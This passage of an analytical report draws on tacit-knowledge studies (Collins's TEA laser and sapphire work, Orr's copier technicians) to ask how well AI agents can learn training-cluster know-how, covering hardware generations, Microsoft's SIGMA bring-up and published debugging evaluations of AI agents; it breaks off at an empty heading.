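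The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses the examples of swimming and riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was fairly small, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory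 with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked at one.

Secrecy was part of the reason. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. In a later *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave the example of the lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long a lead should be. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laser had seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode.

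Experts could also overstate how much precision was needed. For one laser model, the source laboratory described the shape of the electrodes with equations and gave the impression that the electrodes had to match it very precisely. One group found them impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

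Collins warns that the case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the knowledge was visible in the apparatus.

### A measurement that took 20 years to repeat

Collins's later study of sapphire, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), suggests that writing a detail down may not be enough. A crystal's quality factor measures how slowly it stops ringing. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but Collins says that for about 20 years nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million.

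The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it ring and measures how fast the vibration fades. But friction in the thread or in the clamp that holds it drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading.

A group at the University of Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and receiving two one-week visits from a Russian experimenter. He used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate with the crystal. He pumped the air out for only half of Glasgow's usual two and a half hours, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. He greased the thread, sometimes by running it behind his ear. The Glasgow group said the most important thing it learned was patience. It had been tempted to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas he would keep making tiny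 changes for days before he believed one.

Two of these details were already in print. The Russians' book recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread. But readers could easily assume the diagram wasn't meant to show the thread's actual length, and nobody could describe the right amount of fat in words.

An agent could have the same trouble with a lab's runbook (the instructions for its on-call staff), which may list the setting that matters among forty that don't.

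As a partial remedy, Collins suggests that experimenters publish how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes now, so that others know how long to persist. Engineers could easily add a similar figure to their postmortems. If the postmortems show that earlier bugs took several days to find, an agent that reads them has a reason to keep investigating a rare crash for more than an afternoon.

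### Lost designs and war stories

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, draw a bolder conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers. They argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to partly reinvent them, because copying the old designs would not be enough. The evidence for this is indirect, since it hasn't happened.

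An article in The Independent describes how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the engineering. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering design. People who don't do infrastructure work should therefore be cautious about predicting that it will be easy to automate.

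Photocopier repair is a closer parallel to that work. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, studied the company's service technicians and published *Talking About Machines* in 1996. According to Works in Progress, the technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussing them. They learned most from "war stories", in which a technician told the others how he or she had worked through an earlier fault. These stories contained what the manuals left out. The publisher's description of the book, on the bookseller Academic Books' website, calls them the main way technicians kept up with the subtleties of the machines. Diagnosis also took the form of a story, because the technicians had to put together a coherent account of what was wrong with the machine.

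*Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (Geiger, 2008) quotes Orr's conclusion that the technicians were maintaining a triangular relationship between themselves, their customers and the machines. Infrastructure engineers have a similar relationship with researchers and the cluster. When a job hangs because a researcher changed a setting the day before, the quickest way to find the cause may be to ask that researcher. OpenAI's engineers also discussed possible explanations for the crashes in the GPT-4.5 run, although the one they thought least likely was correct.

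### Three kinds of tacit knowledge in a training run

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and that perhaps nobody can. Knowledge that nobody has written down is a very different obstacle for an agent from knowledge that nobody can write down. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge.

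- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unwritten "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or doesn't realise that anyone else needs to know it.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how. Chicago Reference, in its summary of Collins's book on the subject, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle make this kind explicit.
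- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from sharing in the life of a group, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". He gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how much the finished bread may vary and still be acceptable.

He adds that the three usually occur together, and that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. His best-known case therefore supports the late view less than it first appears to, because it shows that people failed to pass on knowledge they could have written down.

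The engineers who run a training cluster have plenty of relational knowledge. Suppose a temperature alarm on one rack has gone off every night since someone moved a sensor. Everyone on call knows to ignore it, but nobody has updated the runbook. Knowing which engineer at a vendor has seen a particular firmware bug is also relational knowledge.

Imbue, which trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a small team, had a good deal of help from partners. Its post *From bare metal to a 70B model* thanks five people at Voltage Park, one of those partners, by first name and says Imbue could not have set up the cluster without its partners. The rest of the post describes the work, from installing the operating system to recovering automatically from errors, and Imbue released many of its scripts with it. Elsewhere, Imbue calls such scripts a "critical (and often undisclosed)" part of training very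 large models. The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle, whom Imbue quotes, pointed out that plenty of model weights were public but nobody had released this kind of material. Imbue's guide shows that a team can write down a lot of this knowledge if it decides to.

Engineers may not notice how much they depend on other people's relational knowledge until they change employers. Yi Tay left Google Brain to co-found the start-up Reka. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, he describes building infrastructure and training models there from scratch. Google had provided its researchers with clusters. At Reka, according to Willison's (2024) summary of the post, Tay had to bargain with many vendors for hardware. Some of it was passable, but some clusters failed every few hours for various reasons.

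Recognising a healthy loss curve is closer to the somatic kind. One Glasgow physicist could tell from the band of grease on the crystal whether there was enough, and he put this down to "a feel". Engineers who have watched many runs learn to judge curves in a similar way. But the curves plot numbers that a program can also read, so the skill doesn't require a human body.

Deciding when to stop a run is the clearest example of unwritten knowledge that a group holds collectively. Rolling back by one day on 16,384 GPUs throws away about 393,000 GPU-hours. Whether a slightly odd loss curve justifies that depends on how much quality the lab would give up to finish sooner, what it has promised customers, and whose opinion carries weight. People learn these standards by working at the lab. Standards also partly determine how quickly people respond to a failure. According to the notes to *The 10,000x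 Yolo Researcher Metagame*, a podcast episode with Tay, when a job dies at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, some people will leave it dead until Monday. An agent is always on duty, so a lab can simply tell it to restart the job.

### What an agent could find out by reading

Much relational knowledge is partly recorded in chat messages, tickets and code. If 20 engineers each write 50 messages a day, they produce 365,000 a year, or roughly 15 million tokens at 40 tokens a message. No new employee will read all of that, but an agent can search it whenever, say, a temperature alarm goes off. It might find that someone asked about the same alarm in March and a colleague told them to ignore it.

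An agent can also learn from what engineers do. By watching the Russian, the Glasgow group picked up his habits, including ones he might not have thought to mention. In a data centre, the system can log every command and configuration change. If experienced engineers always check one network counter before they restart a job, the log would show it even if none of them could say why. Such logs mostly leave out the engineers' reasons and the graphs they looked at and dismissed.

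The laser's circuit diagram left out the length of the lead, but an agent can read the actual code that a training run executes. It can also list every setting and library version on a working job and compare them with those on a failing one. When one British group's apparently exact copy of a laser failed, the group could not explain why and gave up. With software, the comparison would at least reveal any difference in the code or settings. For example, Claude found the debugging flag that was making Anthropic's jobs crash, though Anthropic chose this example.

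Written experience can be wrong, however. The banister rail showed that the laser experts' requirements were stricter than necessary, and about a fifth of the lessons in the Amazon tuning agent's catalogue turned out to be false. An agent that believes everything in the chat archive will repeat old mistakes, such as avoiding a setting because of a bug that was fixed long ago. It could test such a belief on a small job, if the effect also appears at that scale.

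Reading also doesn't give an AI access to what companies keep secret from each other. Nearly every laboratory in Collins's study preferred to give information to people who had something to give back. A vendor's engineer may tell a trusted customer about an embarrassing firmware bug on the phone but not put it in a ticket. A lab's own agent could ask a colleague to call the vendor. An outside developer that has only published reports to train on is in much the same position as the laser builders who had only the papers.

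### Can a model learn the rest through practice?

A supporter of the early view can reply that a model can learn a skill nobody has written down. A neural network learns from examples, much as a cyclist learns by riding. Tacit knowledge was a more serious obstacle for expert systems, an older form of AI in which programmers had to write out an expert's rules.

Collins's own work contains an example that supports this reply. In 2001, he gave speaking well-formed phrases in one's native language as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now produce such phrases easily after training on text, so at least some of what looked like the hardest kind of tacit knowledge could be learned from enough written examples. Collins left room for surprises of this sort. He also argues that we should not say that machines have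 knowledge at all, because they don't share our social life, but a lab mainly needs to know whether an agent's decisions are good.

The supply of examples is more of a problem, though it looks reasonably good for loss curves, because labs train many small models and know how each one turned out. A model could learn to predict from the first half of a curve whether the run will recover. It would still have to apply that skill to flagship runs, which are few and differ in size and design from all earlier runs.

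Deciding when to stop a run is much harder to practise, because the lab sees only the outcome of the option it chose. If it rolls back, it never finds out whether the loss would have recovered by itself. On a small job, engineers can copy the run when they are unsure and try both options. An extra day on 64 GPUs uses about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 393,000 on the full cluster. Thousands of such pairs might teach an agent when waiting tends to be the better choice, but not how much delay its lab would accept for a slightly better model.

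The lab can avoid part of this problem by setting the standard in advance. For example, its leaders might decide to roll the run back if the loss stays a certain amount above the forecast for 2,000 steps. An agent can follow such a rule, but someone still has to choose the numbers and notice when a run has gone wrong in a way the rule doesn't cover.

### Hands and materials

Some obstacles in these cases came from physical skill and have little equivalent in training runs, but others apply almost unchanged.

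| What people had to learn | Counterpart in a training run | How far an agent could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| How close to mount the laser's capacitor | A setting that no document mentions | Well, if it can compare working and failing jobs |
| How much grease to put on the thread, how to clamp it | Cleaning an optical connector, seating a card properly | Only as instructions for a technician |
| How long to keep trying before believing a result | How long to pursue a rare crash | Probably well, if past efforts are on record |
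| What other laboratories were holding back | Unpublished scripts, a vendor's known bugs | Well inside its own lab, poorly elsewhere |
| How much a baker's bread may vary | How much lost quality or time the lab will accept | Partly, from rules and past decisions |

Physical skill matters most when a lab brings up a new cluster. An agent can work out that a link is failing, but a person has to go to the rack, and may notice there that a cable is bent too sharply or that a fan sounds wrong. If the technician reports only that they replaced the cable, the agent never learns about the bend. A photograph or a fuller note would solve that problem. Once the cluster is running steadily, engineers do most of their work on screens, where an agent can see nearly everything they see. New chips will make some of what the agent learns there out of date.

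## Does each new generation of hardware reset the know-how?

A new generation of accelerators resets only part of the know-how. The fastest kernels, the workarounds for firmware bugs and the record of which parts tend to fail go out of date, but engineers still narrow down faults in much the same way. Old incident records become less useful for training an agent, but engineers' experience also becomes less useful, so it isn't obvious whether new hardware sets back agents or engineers more.

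### What changes with the chips

The move from NVIDIA's H100 to its GB200 NVL72 changed much at once. H100s usually come in air-cooled servers, each with eight GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. A GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the later GB300 version, in which 18 trays hold the GPUs and nine hold the switches. Each GPU can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with the others.

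With new hardware, engineers have to work out again how to split a model across GPUs, and the best split doesn't depend only on how many GPUs are grouped together. Patel and Nishball (2025) explain in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that one 175-billion-parameter model trains better on H100s if each layer is split across four GPUs instead of all eight in a server. Splitting it eight ways leaves each GPU with matrices too thin to process efficiently.

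Spares work differently too. ByteDance needed only four spare machines for a job on 1,024, because they came from a shared pool. In an NVL72 rack, a replacement from another rack would not share the rack's fast links. Reflection therefore gave its main job 16 of the 18 four-GPU machines in each rack, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and kept the other two as spares that ran less important work until needed. For 6,144 GPUs, that meant 192 spare machines in 96 racks.

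New chips also bring new number formats. NVIDIA reports further training gains from NVFP4, a 4-bit format, on its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so engineers have to find out which calculations still work with so little precision.

Software often lags behind the hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that compilation failed at first on a cluster of 504 Blackwell B200 GPUs because Triton, a widely used tool for writing kernels, didn't yet support the new version of CUDA.

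The mix of faults also changes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, the previous generation. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) identifies the GPU's system processor as a weak point. The older chips covered by most earlier failure studies didn't have this processor.

On the B200 cluster, 5 of 17 failures were NVLink errors. In a set of ByteDance records, NVLink errors caused only 1.7% of failures, and memory errors were the most common cause at 39%. The two companies counted failures differently, and two of the B200 machines had repeated NVLink faults, so the real gap may be smaller. But an agent that had learned ByteDance's frequencies would probably have looked for the wrong fault first on the B200 cluster.

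### The first years on a new chip

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one, including the leading labs, had yet completed a large training run on GB200 NVL72. The copper backplane that carries the NVLink connections was still unreliable after long acceptance tests, and operators complained about the tools for diagnosing it.

By mid-2026, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reported benchmark runs on 8,192 GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks. These runs took about seven and two minutes, which is too short to tell us much about uptime. Reflection's 21.9-day run on GB300s is better evidence. Its goodput was 77%, well below the 90% or more that Meta reported on H100s, although the two companies may measure goodput differently.

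Training on a chip keeps getting faster long after its release. Patel and Nishball found that MFU on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through software alone, although the chip had been in mass use since 2023. On GB300, throughput on a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark rose from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU between November 2025 and June 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. NVIDIA attributes the gain to software and says that JAX, a framework for writing training code, became nearly ten times as fast on the same task in six months. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own product, but some knowledge about what runs fastest clearly goes out of date within one generation.

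Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in August 2026, about six months after Tom's Hardware reported the first samples in *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. It has new memory and a new version of NVLink, but the NVL72 rack again joins 72 GPUs, so more of the rack-level experience should carry over than in the move from H100 to Blackwell. NVIDIA's finance chief said cable-free trays would make it more resilient than Blackwell. No reliability figures from a large Rubin run appear to be public yet. In November, ASUS was still planning to increase its shipments of Rubin racks, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026).

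### SIGMA

*SIGMA*, published by Microsoft Research in December 2025, gives the fullest account of training on "early-life" accelerators, though it doesn't name the chip or its maker. The cluster it describes had up to 2,144 accelerators.

At first, a cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators had 5.5 disruptions a day. Jobs on 1,440 or more accelerators typically ran for 2.7 hours before failing. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped about as often on roughly ten times as many accelerators. Many jobs failed within 20 minutes of starting, which suggested that some machines were already faulty. A notable share of the faults had no defined error code, and some jobs hung.

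The team also found that the software miscalculated attention gradients, matrix multiplications and normalization. One attention bug took four days to diagnose. Another failure took 14 days to diagnose and wasted 15 days of training, but it was caused by how the team had initialized part of the model. On an established chip, engineers might have suspected the model sooner.

The Microsoft team began testing machines before each job and automated detection, restarts and repair requests. The results improved quickly.

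| Measure (2025) | March | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest large job before a failure | 24 hours | 37 hours | 80 hours |
| Average time to resume a job | 2.5 hours | 22 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Hardware failures recovered automatically | 43% | 88% | 98% |
| Time to detect and revalidate a faulty machine | 56 hours | 31 hours | 5 hours |
| Accelerator hours in effective use | 12% | 85% | 94% |

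Some of these figures make the system look better than it was. Effective use was low in March mainly because jobs occupied only about 13% of the available hours. The first row gives each month's best job, not a typical one. The repair times assume that replacement hardware is immediately available. The paper also describes recovery in March as entirely manual, which is inconsistent with the 43% figure.

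The paper's system for finding unknown faults uses three language-model agents.

1. An exploration agent suggests where the fault might lie, for example in the network.
2. A data analysis agent writes code that compares each machine with the others in the job and with its own history on the same workload.
3. A reasoning agent accepts the diagnosis if one machine repeatedly stands out. If none does, it sends its findings back to the exploration agent for another round.
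4. The system removes the suspected machine and checks whether the job recovers.

A separate loop writes rules so that scripts can recognize the fault next time. A program first selects the most informative measurements and retrieves similar past jobs with the opposite label. One agent then writes a detection rule as code, another runs it and fixes errors, and a third tests it on held-out data. The loop rejects any version that is less accurate than the one before.

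In one case, the same memory error message could come from a user's program or from broken hardware. The loop took three rounds and less than an hour to produce a rule that told the two causes apart. In the other, a "not a number" value had spread across 2,048 accelerators. The agents narrowed the search to seven machines and then to one, and removing that machine confirmed the diagnosis.

These are two selected successes, with no count of failures. According to an appendix, the agents were not yet running online and only assisted engineers offline. The improvements in the table therefore came mostly from validation tests and fixed rules, although agents may have helped write some of those rules.

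Training speed also improved, with MFU rising from 9.9% to 21.1% over 12 weeks. Part of the gain came from more than doubling the batch size and removing one of the model's 64 layers, so not all of it reflects better use of the chip. With a language model's help, the team found two causes of irregular slowdowns that were unrelated to the new accelerator, the operating system's file cache and Python's memory clean-up. Fixing them raised average throughput from 85% to 98% of its peak.

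### Who adapts faster?

Stale records hurt an agent most if it relies on having seen many examples. At Meta's rate, a lab would need more than 13 months of incidents to be 95% sure of seeing at least ten examples of a fault that causes 0.5% of them. By then, the next chip may have arrived. New hardware fails more often. At the rate Microsoft first saw, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators would reach the same number of disruptions in about eight weeks, but the next firmware update might remove many of those faults.

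Engineers face the same problem. By August 2025, people at the leading labs had roughly two years of experience with H100s and still couldn't complete a large run on GB200 racks. An agent wouldn't necessarily have done better, because the hardware was unreliable and the diagnostic tools were poor. An agent can't reason about measurements that nobody collects. Microsoft's team let operators request a new metric in a short configuration file, which cut the wait for new data from weeks to minutes.

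Once the measurements exist, an agent has some advantages. It can read a new manual and the driver's source code on the day they appear, then run hundreds of small tests. GPT-6 Astra's strong results at writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware suggest that this works for kernels, where an agent can check its answer against a slower reference version. Much of the bring-up work also happens before the flagship run starts, when mistakes do less damage.

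However, manuals can be misleading. NVIDIA tells operators they can ignore memory errors that the hardware has corrected. On the B200 cluster, one GPU accumulated such corrections in 254 rows of memory, most of them within about a week, and later disappeared from the system without raising an error code. An agent that followed NVIDIA's advice would have missed the warning, though one that compared the GPU with its neighbours might have noticed it.

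### What expires and what lasts

| Tends to expire | Tends to last |
|---|---|
| The fastest kernel for an operation | Checking a new kernel against a trusted slower one |
| The best split for one model on one chip | Keeping the heaviest communication on the fastest links |
| Which error code needs a reboot | Comparing a suspect machine with its peers and its own past |
| Which component fails most often | Expecting one slow or stopped machine to hold up the rest |
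| Workarounds for a firmware bug | Changing one thing at a time |

The methods carry over to new hardware because they depend on how synchronous training works. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) recommends recording whether each communication step has started, so that engineers can find the first one that failed. This technique works for any chips that have to wait for each other.

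Microsoft's numerical checks are similarly general. The team ran the same components on the new chips and on established ones, then compared their outputs, parameters and gradients after ten training steps. Some differences came only from the random number generators, so someone still had to decide which ones mattered.

New hardware would soon make many old incident records obsolete, which weakens the argument that automation will come late because agents lack those records. Papers and manuals already describe many of the lasting methods, and a general-purpose model has probably been trained on them. Experienced engineers keep more of an advantage in unwritten judgement, such as how long to investigate a rare crash, because that judgement depends less on the chip.

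### How long the know-how stays useful

How long chip-specific knowledge stays useful depends on the gap between generations and on the bring-up period. If both stay constant, the next generation takes over the flagship run one gap plus one bring-up period after the current chips arrive. A fact learned on the first day is useful for that whole time, and one learned at the end of bring-up is useful for one gap.

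The gap between hardware generations seems to be one to two years. NVIDIA plans a new generation every year, but labs were still waiting to use GB200 racks for large runs about two years after the H100 entered mass use. Bring-up took about five months at Microsoft and may take closer to a year for a design as new as the GB200 rack.

| | Yearly chips, 5-month bring-up | Two-year gap, 12-month bring-up |
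|---|---|---|
| Learned on the first day | 17 months | 36 months |
| Learned at the end of bring-up | 12 months | 24 months |
| Learned halfway through the chip's time on flagship runs | 6 months | 12 months |

A reasonable rough estimate is therefore that facts that hold for a whole hardware generation stay useful for one to two years. Kernel tricks can expire sooner, while facts about the rack may last longer. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that manufacturing problems have delayed NVIDIA's next rack design. If the 72-GPU design remains standard until 2028, experience with it will have stayed useful for about three years.

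If a lab trains an agent on incidents from one chip, the chip-specific knowledge is therefore useful for perhaps a year or two. The lab would probably do better to train the agent on general methods and keep error codes, known bugs and fault frequencies in documents that engineers can update. The agent could then use the updated documents as soon as new chips arrive.

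## How well do AI agents diagnose training failures so far?

When given the code and the logs, AI agents can now diagnose most of the bugs in research code that once took experienced people hours or days to find. They do much worse when nothing in the evidence points to the faulty part. Most published results come from labs that sell the agents, and hardly any concern failing hardware or faults that appear only on a full cluster.

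### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

The test closest to the engineers' real work was OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which OpenAI built from 20 problems it had encountered in its own research and engineering. Each had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, hence the name, and had delayed a major project by at least a day. Some had affected the outcome of large training runs and launches. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the problems included unexpected drops in performance, odd training measurements and subtle coding errors.

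For each problem, the model worked in a container (an isolated computing environment) with access to the code and to files from the original run. It had to find and explain the cause. OpenAI scored single attempts, so a model got no credit for being right on its second try.

Scores were very low. In December 2025, the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its 8.33% was still the best score in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking had not beaten it. OpenAI seems to have averaged several attempts per problem, because no whole number of problems out of 20 gives 8.33%, but five successes in 60 attempts would. With only 20 problems, a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

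At face value, this was strong evidence for the late view, because the best model failed more than nine times out of ten at the kind of diagnosis that delays large projects. But OpenAI later found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for dropping the test, but does not say how many problems were affected. If 10 of the 20 problems were impossible, the best model solved about 17% of the rest, and if 16 were impossible, it solved about 42%.

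A training failure that engineers could diagnose at the time can be impossible to diagnose in a test. An engineer who lacks evidence can add a measurement and rerun the job, or ask the colleague who changed the code. A model that has only the saved files may be missing the fact that identified the cause.

### The 41 research bugs

OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. One of them, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment, without any hint of what to look for.

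GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September, consistent with 32 successes out of 41. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. OpenAI calls the score a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but still below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. It defines High as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. Astra's successor met that threshold in November, so agents can probably debug better now than the 78% suggests.

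OpenAI chose debugging because it expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability. Many debugging tasks require a search through large amounts of information but no new infrastructure. If OpenAI is right, agents will become good at finding bugs before they become good at much of the rest of research. But its argument doesn't cover some cluster faults, which leave too little information to search.

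### Why the two scores don't form a trend

The 8% score in March and the 78% score in September come from tests that differ in almost every way, so comparing them doesn't show that agents became competent in six months.

| | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Internal Research Debugging Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 research and engineering bottlenecks | 41 bugs in research experiments |
| Original effort | More than a day for a team | Hours to days for experienced researchers |
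| Task | Find and explain the cause | Find and resolve the bug |
| Known flaw | Some problems were impossible | None reported |
| Score | 8.33%, the best as of March 2026 | 78.05%, GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

The newer bugs may have been easier. Removing the impossible problems would also have raised the scores, even if the models had not improved.

A fairer comparison comes from a test that both GPT-5.2-Codex and Astra took. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the faulty code behind real failures in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. With the same basic agent software, GPT-5.2-Codex found 59.5% of the faulty code blocks, while Astra found 72.6% and used about a fifth as many tokens. The increase in faulty code found is a real improvement in roughly nine months, but it is far smaller than the jump from 8% to 78%.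 The gain on training problems could be larger, since this test covers other kinds of software.

### How research bugs differ from cluster faults

A bug in an experiment's code usually appears every time the code runs, so a researcher or an agent can test a fix by rerunning the experiment on a few GPUs. But when a fault in a large run is intermittent, even an agent that reasons very well about code may have to wait hours to find out whether its fix worked.

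A cluster fault may also have a physical cause that the agent can't read directly, such as a damaged cable or a GPU that miscalculates only with certain numbers. An agent won't find either by reading the code more carefully, but it might still identify the right machine by comparing measurements across the cluster.

A test made up of known bugs also leaves out false alarms. During the GPT-4.5 run, one engineer guessed that about half of the worrying trends were harmless. Suppose an agent always finds something to blame, even when nothing is wrong, and is right 78% of the time when there is a real fault. If half of the alarms are harmless, it will correctly diagnose only 39% of all alarms. To measure this, a lab would have to include cases in which nothing is wrong.

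The two kinds of problem do overlap. Faulty code caused most of the illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's large jobs and the worst bug in the GPT-4.5 run. An agent that can find 32 of 41 research bugs would probably have helped with both. Agents will probably be able to diagnose software faults on large runs well before they can diagnose the whole range of faults.

### The crash at Anthropic

Anthropic's debugging-flag case is better evidence than a test in one respect, because the incident was live and nobody yet knew the answer. Claude worked through the running jobs and changed one environment setting at a time until it isolated the flag, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days.

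The incident also suited an agent unusually well. The crashes were known to have begun with a routine upgrade, and they affected tens of thousands of jobs, most of which must have been far smaller than a flagship run. Claude therefore had many examples to compare and could presumably test each setting on a small job.

The same method would be much slower on a large run. If each test took three minutes, Claude could have run 40 in two hours. If each test also needed a ten-minute restart of a large cluster, those 40 tests would take almost nine hours, or about 142,000 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs. Testing half of the settings at once would reduce the number of tests, but only if the crash occurs every time and a single setting causes it.

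Anthropic chose to publish this incident, so it can't show how often Claude succeeds. The incident comes from the company's most open-ended coding tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on these tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of them have nothing to do with failing runs, and the mix changes over time.

Another copy of Claude judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This measure is sensible for most coding work, but a diagnosis that seems right when the session ends can turn out to be wrong when the crash returns days later.

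### Choosing the next step

Diagnosis is largely a series of decisions about what to check next, and a bad decision can waste a day. Anthropic tested the ability to make these decisions on sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing.

The company found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

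The comparison favored the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also ran it on 127 moments when the human's next move had been strong, and in those the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of when a lab should let the model choose. Suppose a share *p* of moments resembles the first set and the rest resemble the second. The model then makes the better suggestion in

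0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

of all cases. This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 68%. The model would therefore have to take over from people who were going wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions, which hardly describes experienced engineers. The calculation is generous to the human if many of the model's losing suggestions were nearly as good.

A lab can still benefit without letting the model decide. An engineer who has been stuck for three hours is probably at one of the bad moments and could ask the model for a second opinion. But people often don't notice a detour while they are on it.

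The judge also had evidence only of where the human's choice had led. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict the result, and an idea that sounds good can fail for reasons that appear only when someone tries it. Using one Claude to judge another may add some bias too, although the low score on the second set suggests that the judge doesn't favour the models regardless of quality.

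### Fewer questions for human colleagues

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers everyday use of coding agents across a whole research organisation and sorts the tokens they produced by type of work. In January 2026, the largest category was writing code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with especially notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of the tokens.

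This is roughly the order the early view predicts, since agents were helping to watch and repair experiments while people still decided which ones to run. But token counts don't measure how well agents do this work, because an agent can use a lot of tokens reading logs without finding anything.

OpenAI's support channels provide some evidence that help from AI agents works. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that has taken up those questions. Meanwhile, the number of experiments per researcher rose to its highest level since tracking began, so one might have expected more questions.

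The questions that disappeared were probably the easier ones, such as why a job won't start or which setting a library expects. We also can't tell from a quiet channel how many researchers accepted an agent's workaround without learning the cause. And these researchers were asking about their own experiments, whereas the on-call team for a flagship run handles the problems that everyone else has tried and failed to solve.

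OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line hint or a complete change of direction, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two.

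Waiting for even a one-line hint from an engineer can waste a lot of compute on a large run. If a cluster of 16,384 GPUs sits idle for 20 minutes while the agent waits, the lab loses about 5,500 GPU-hours, compared with fewer than three for the same delay on an eight-GPU experiment.

An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. That could make agents look better at diagnosis than they are. When a run has a rare crash, the outcome often stays uncertain for days, so the hardest diagnoses are among the tasks most likely to be missing.

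### Real bugs in distributed systems

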